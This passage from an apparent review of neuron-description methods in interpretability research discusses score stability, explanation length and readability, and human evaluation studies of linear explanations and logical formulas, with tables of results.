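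Resampling takes little extra compute because the networks process each picture only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 runs added about 30% to the total time. Yan and colleagues didn't try resampling on linear explanations, where it could also show how much each weight varies.

Scores for language models can be much less stable, partly because they often depend on a few examples per unit. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* repeatedly scored about 250 sparse autoencoder units in each of two models, drawing new activating examples at random each time. None of the variation in simulation scores reflected lasting differences between units. The ten best units in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the descriptions while keeping the examples fixed made little difference. Average scores over all the units were steadier, which can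 hide how unstable the individual scores are. Choices such as the text dataset and the random draw also accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did. A difference between two autoencoders' scores on one dataset and one draw may therefore have little to do with which is easier to interpret.

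## Readability and human ratings

A fidelity score measures how well a description predicts a neuron's activations, but not whether people can understand it. The regression behind a linear explanation can give hundreds of concepts a non-zero weight. Such a sum might predict the activations better than any short explanation, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it. *Beyond Top Activations* notes that more complex explanations are usually more accurate but harder to understand. They also take more work to check, because someone has to judge every concept.

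Researchers rarely measure readability itself. Most limit the length of a description and assume that a short one is readable.

### Length

In language-model work, *Automating interpretability with agents* limits an explanation to one or two brief sentences. Linear explanations can have up to ten concepts, but the search usually stops well before that because each added concept must raise the correlation by at least 0.02. The table gives the average number of concepts that Oikarinen and Weng (2024) needed.

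| Network | Explanations from labels | Explanations from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.37 | 4.68 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.70 | 4.25 |
| VGG-16 | 7.60 | 6.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.97 | 1.82 |
| ViT-L/32 | 1.53 | 1.51 |

A neuron can have a short explanation without being simple. Oikarinen and Weng think the transformer neurons have either one clear meaning or no describable meaning, and both groups get short explanations. In the second group, the search stops early because adding concepts doesn't improve the explanation. The same seems to happen in the first stage of ResNet-50, where explanations from labels average only 1.98 concepts and have a correlation score of about 0.10.

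The required gain, which Oikarinen and Weng call the tolerance, controls the trade-off between length and fit. Suppose seven unrelated concepts have correlations of 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.13, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06 with a neuron. The search adds them in that order, and the tolerance determines when it stops.

| Tolerance | Concepts in the explanation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 0.38 |
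| 0.01 | 5 | 0.39 |
| 0.005 | 6 | 0.40 |

In this example, the fit improves noticeably from two concepts to four, but very little from four to six. The right setting depends on the neuron and on how much a reader is willing to read, and 0.02 is a judgment call.

*Beyond Top Activations* used the simulator from the 2024 comparison to score linear explanations limited to one concept, so readers can see what the extra concepts achieve in practice.

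| Explanation | One concept | Full length |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 0.179 | 0.292 |
| ResNet-50, SigLIP | 0.241 | 0.377 |
| ViT-B/16, labels | 0.270 | 0.324 |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP | 0.297 | 0.349 |

Showing readers only the first concept would lower the correlation by more than a third for ResNet-50 and by about a sixth for the transformer. Asking people to read a longer description is therefore much easier to justify for ResNet-50.

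### Unfamiliar words

A four-word explanation doesn't help a reader who doesn't know the words. Oikarinen and Weng give the example of "leporid", the WordNet category for rabbits, which they say is very hard for the simulator to interpret. They think such names partly explain why explanations from labels score lower than the SigLIP versions. Most people would also struggle with "leporid". Replacing it with "rabbit or hare" would fix this case without changing the regression.

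Common words can also mislead. One VGG-16 neuron has the explanation

1.78 × trees + 1.61 × large natural outdoor scenes + 1.33 × ray + 1.30 × porcupine + 1.18 × elephant + 0.80 × aquatic mammals + 0.36.

"Ray" is a class of fish, but a reader who sees it after "trees" and "outdoor scenes" might well think of sunlight. CLIP-Dissect labels this neuron "sunset", which would make this misreading even more likely.

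For another neuron, in ResNet-50, the label version includes "coral reef", "coelenterate" (the group that includes jellyfish), "digital clock", "fish" and "invertebrate". The SigLIP version includes "fluorescent", "diving", "aquarium", "darkness" and "digital clock". The second list uses easier words and gives a better hint that the neuron may respond to bright shapes on a dark background, but the reader still has to infer that pattern from either list.

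*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) criticizes Network Dissection for equating interpretability with matching a named concept. People may recognize a pattern they have no word for, and a unit that matches a word in a dataset may still be hard to predict. Testing whether people can predict a neuron's activation from its description would measure readability more directly. The human prediction experiments described earlier gave people example pictures instead of text, so they measured how understandable the neurons were rather than their descriptions.

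### Five formulas or one sum

La Rosa and colleagues' method also covers the whole activation range, using five formulas of up to three concepts each. Oikarinen and Weng object that these up to 15 concepts "interact in complicated ways", and argue that a weighted sum is about as complete and much simpler.

The two require different work from a reader. With

4.02 × seafood + 3.81 × crustacean + 3.47 × wind instrument + 0.44,

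the reader decides which of three things are in the picture and adds the numbers. A picture of a flute gets 3.91. With five formulas, the reader has to look for up to 15 things, work out which formulas hold and then choose between the corresponding ranges. The formula for the lowest range is often something like "black or blue or grey", which holds for almost any picture, so several formulas will often hold together.

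The extra reading doesn't produce better predictions, at least by the automatic score in *Beyond Top Activations*.

| Description | Number of concepts | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One formula, Mu and Andreas | 3 | 0.140 | 0.047 |
| One formula, INVERT | 3 | 0.234 | 0.110 |
| Five ranges, one concept each | 5 | 0.099 | 0.053 |
| Five ranges, three concepts each | 15 | 0.151 | 0.057 |
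| Linear explanation, SigLIP | 4.7 and 1.8 | 0.377 | 0.349 |

This comparison puts the formulas at a disadvantage. All of them except INVERT's describe where in a picture the neuron is active, which the test ignores. The transformer neurons have no locations, so the researchers gave these methods a grid with the same value everywhere. The rule for combining five formulas into one prediction is also crude, since it adds up the midpoints of all the ranges whose formulas seem to hold. A better rule might help, but the formulas would have to predict much better to justify using three times as many concepts.

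### Asking people to judge the concepts

*Beyond Top Activations* (final version, 2026) is the largest human evaluation of these methods. It aimed to replace SigLIP's judgements with people's while still scoring labels by correlation over all inputs, because ratings of the top pictures alone can't show that a label is too general.

Getting that score from people is expensive. The researchers used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each task showed one description and 15 pictures, and the rater selected the pictures that showed the concept. A task cost $0.06 including fees, or 0.4 cents per picture. Having three people judge all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures would cost $600 for a single description.

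To reduce the cost of labeling, the researchers used importance sampling rather than a small random sample. If a concept appears in 1% of the pictures, a random sample of 180 contains only about two examples. The correlation is an average of one product per picture, so pictures with large products affect it most. The best plan is therefore to choose each picture with a probability proportional to the size of its product. Since the true labels are unknown in advance, SigLIP estimates them. A fifth of the sampling stays uniform in case SigLIP's estimates are wrong.

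Suppose the neuron is active on exactly the 1% of pictures that show the concept, and SigLIP recognizes all of them. About 143 of the 180 sampled pictures will then show the concept. The correction for this oversampling gives each of those pictures about an eightieth of the weight it would have in a random sample, and each of the others nearly five times the weight.

In simulations, this reduced the number of pictures needed by a factor of about 13. The benefit depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. With 180 pictures, the typical relative error in the correlation fell from 68% to 9% for concepts SigLIP recognizes almost perfectly, but only from 27.1% to 26.8% for those it recognizes little better than chance.

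Raters also make mistakes, about 23% of the time in a trial with known answers. This is a serious problem for rare concepts. In the example above, a correct label should score 1. If one person judged every picture and made random errors at that rate, wrong "yes" answers would outnumber right ones by about 30 to 1, and the score would fall to 0.13. A majority vote among three people would raise it only to 0.21.

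The researchers combined the answers using Bayes' rule instead of a vote. They started from a prior probability that the concept is present, either 5% for every picture or SigLIP's estimate for that picture, and updated it with each answer. The table shows the resulting probability for the 5% prior and for a picture on which SigLIP's estimate is inconclusive.

| "Yes" answers out of three | Prior of 5% | Prior of 50% |
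|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 97% |
| 2 | 15% | 77% |
| 1 | 2% | 23% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 3% |

With the 5% prior, two votes out of three are weak evidence, because two people are more likely to select a picture by mistake than a rare concept is to appear in it. Treating these votes as weak evidence raises the score in the example from 0.21 to 0.35. Real errors are probably less damaging than random ones, since few people would mistake a truck for a dog.

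According to *Beyond Top Activations*, the Bayesian method cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 3. Together, the two techniques reduced the cost of the study from about $90,000 to $2,160. In the 2025 workshop version, Oikarinen and colleagues had estimated larger savings of about 30 times from sampling and 5 times from pooling answers.

### What the raters' answers showed

The main study covered 100 random neurons from the last stage of ResNet-50 and 100 from the last block of ViT-B/16, with 180 pictures per description and three raters per picture. It compared five methods, including two that use language models (DnD and MAIA). The table gives the average correlation under the fixed 5% prior, where only human answers determine whether a concept is present, and under the SigLIP prior.

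| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, fixed prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear explanations have the highest average in every column, but their lead over CLIP-Dissect is uncertain. With the fixed prior, the lead isn't statistically significant on either network (p = 0.06 and 0.43). With the SigLIP prior, it is significant on both (p = 0.002 and 0.004), but Oikarinen and Weng also used SigLIP to generate the linear explanations, so the prior may favor those explanations. One part of the *Beyond Top Activations* supplement lists the same SigLIP model for the prior that they used, while another part lists a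 larger one. Replacing the prior's model with SigLIP 2 didn't change the result, but SigLIP 2 belongs to the same family.

The lead over the other three methods is significant with either prior. MAIA and DnD may do better with newer models, because the study ran them with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024. MAIA sometimes wrote the best description of any method, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" for one ResNet-50 neuron. For other neurons, its description was too specific, or it returned only "Undetermined Selectivity".

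The human-only scores for linear explanations are about half the automatic score on ResNet-50 and about a third of it on ViT-B/16. It isn't clear which is more accurate. Raters agreed much less in this study than in the trial. Agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B/16, compared with 0.40 in the trial and 0.77 when three of the researchers did the rating. Carelessness accounts for some of this, but careful raters would also disagree about a vague description. Agreement on each method's descriptions could therefore serve as a rough measure of readability, but the study reports agreement only for each network, not for each method.

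At this budget, human ratings were no more accurate than SigLIP. In the trial, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description, and the main study collected 540. But the trial used ImageNet classes chosen for being fairly unambiguous, which SigLIP recognizes well. People may have more of an advantage on a phrase like MAIA's.

The researchers reduced every linear explanation to a single concept and asked raters whether that concept was in the picture, so the raters never saw a weighted sum. The researchers also didn't show them how active the neuron was or ask them to predict it. The study is therefore evidence that the regression selects good concepts, and it relies less on SigLIP than the automatic score does. It doesn't test whether a weighted sum of several concepts is readable. Some neurons, such as a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to both trains and invertebrates,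 clearly need more than one concept.

### Ratings of logical formulas

In their work on open vocabularies, La Rosa and Gilpin asked people to rate formulas more directly. They recruited 100 people with experience of AI evaluation tasks through Prolific, a survey platform, and excluded three who finished suspiciously fast. Participants saw a formula beside pictures that showed only the regions that strongly activated the neuron. They rated how many of the formula's concepts met a criterion, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The three criteria were whether the concepts appeared in the visible regions (alignment), whether they were at the right level of detail (precision), and whether they helped with the network's task (relevance).

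The formulas came from human outlines, from a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary, or from La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method.

| Network | Source of outlines | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Humans | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes | Fixed vocabulary | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes | Open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | Humans (scene dataset) | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
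| Birds | Fixed vocabulary | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | Open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

On the scene network, the open vocabulary did about as well as human-drawn outlines. Its clearest advantage was in relevance on the bird network, where the formulas could include species and colours.

The fixed vocabulary got the highest alignment rating on the bird network because its formulas all included "bird", often with nothing else, and every picture in the dataset shows a bird. Participants also rated these formulas almost as precise as the open-vocabulary ones, even when the visible regions showed only heads or wings. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that non-experts find it hard to give a low rating to a label that is true, and that a one-concept formula forces a choice between "all" and "none", where people tend to choose "all". If so, short, general descriptions get high ratings of this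 kind whether or not they are informative.

The averages are also based on few neurons. The 120 questions covered 18 combinations of network, method and criterion, and within each network every question was about a different neuron. If the questions were evenly divided, each figure in the table covers six or seven neurons, and no two methods described the same ones. Large differences, such as 4.30 against 1.51, are probably real despite this, but small ones may not be.

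Participants counted concepts, so they didn't have to interpret AND, OR or NOT. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people can read the logic, which is what distinguishes a formula from a list. It also covered only the highest activation range, so participants didn't have to read five formulas together. La Rosa and Gilpin write that formulas currently take expertise to interpret and are useful mainly to people who build or analyze the model. They recommend automatic scores as the main way to evaluate the formulas.

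### Whether readers understand the weights

Oikarinen and Weng describe linear explanations as easy to comprehend, but they didn't test this on readers, and neither did the human evaluations above. Human tests are scarce in this field. Colin and colleagues note that even direct comparisons between neurons and learned directions remain limited.

Readers may misread a weight as a measure of importance, or see a meaningful difference between 2.8 × snowmobile and 2.6 × ski. The weights in SigLIP explanations can also lead a person to predict activations that are too high. In the seafood example, a lobster on a plate is both seafood and a crustacean, so a reader would predict 4.02 + 3.81 + 0.44 = 8.27, which is above the highest activation of most of the neurons quoted earlier. The weights are large partly to compensate for SigLIP's low probabilities, but a person who sees a lobster would treat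 its probability as 1.

One way to test understanding is to show people a description and two pictures, and ask which picture activates the neuron more. We can use the toy neuron (activation 5 for two pictures of snow, 2 for ten of dogs, 0 for eight others) to calculate how well a perfect reader would do if they guessed whenever the description didn't settle the answer. The toy neuron has 116 pairs of pictures with different activations.

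| Description | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| snow | 66% |
| snow; dogs | 91% |
| 5 × snow + 2 × dog | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes from naming the second concept. The weights help only when one picture shows snow and the other a dog, which happens in 20 of the 116 pairs, so an experiment with random pairs could miss their benefit. A better experiment would include many pairs in which the two pictures show different concepts named in the explanation, and a control group that gets the same concepts without numbers. A third group could get words such as "strongly" and "weakly", which might work as well as numbers.

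Another open question is whether weighted sums help anyone find or fix a fault. *Beyond Top Activations* includes one practical test, but it didn't involve human readers. For each class in a new dataset, the researchers picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose description was closest in meaning to the class name, then measured how well its activation identified the class. Neurons picked using linear explanations did slightly better than those picked using CLIP-Dissect on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (average AUC of 0.787 against 0.763) and almost the same on scenes (0.727 against 0.726).

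Researchers could test whether weighted sums help people by using a network with a known fault that involves a neuron's weaker activations. For example, they could train a classifier on pictures in which one class usually appears beside an irrelevant object, then find a neuron that responds moderately to that object and strongly to something else. Some participants would get weighted sums for a set of neurons, others would get single labels, and both groups would try to pick the neuron to remove. A single label would probably leave out the object, so the weighted sum should help if people can use it.
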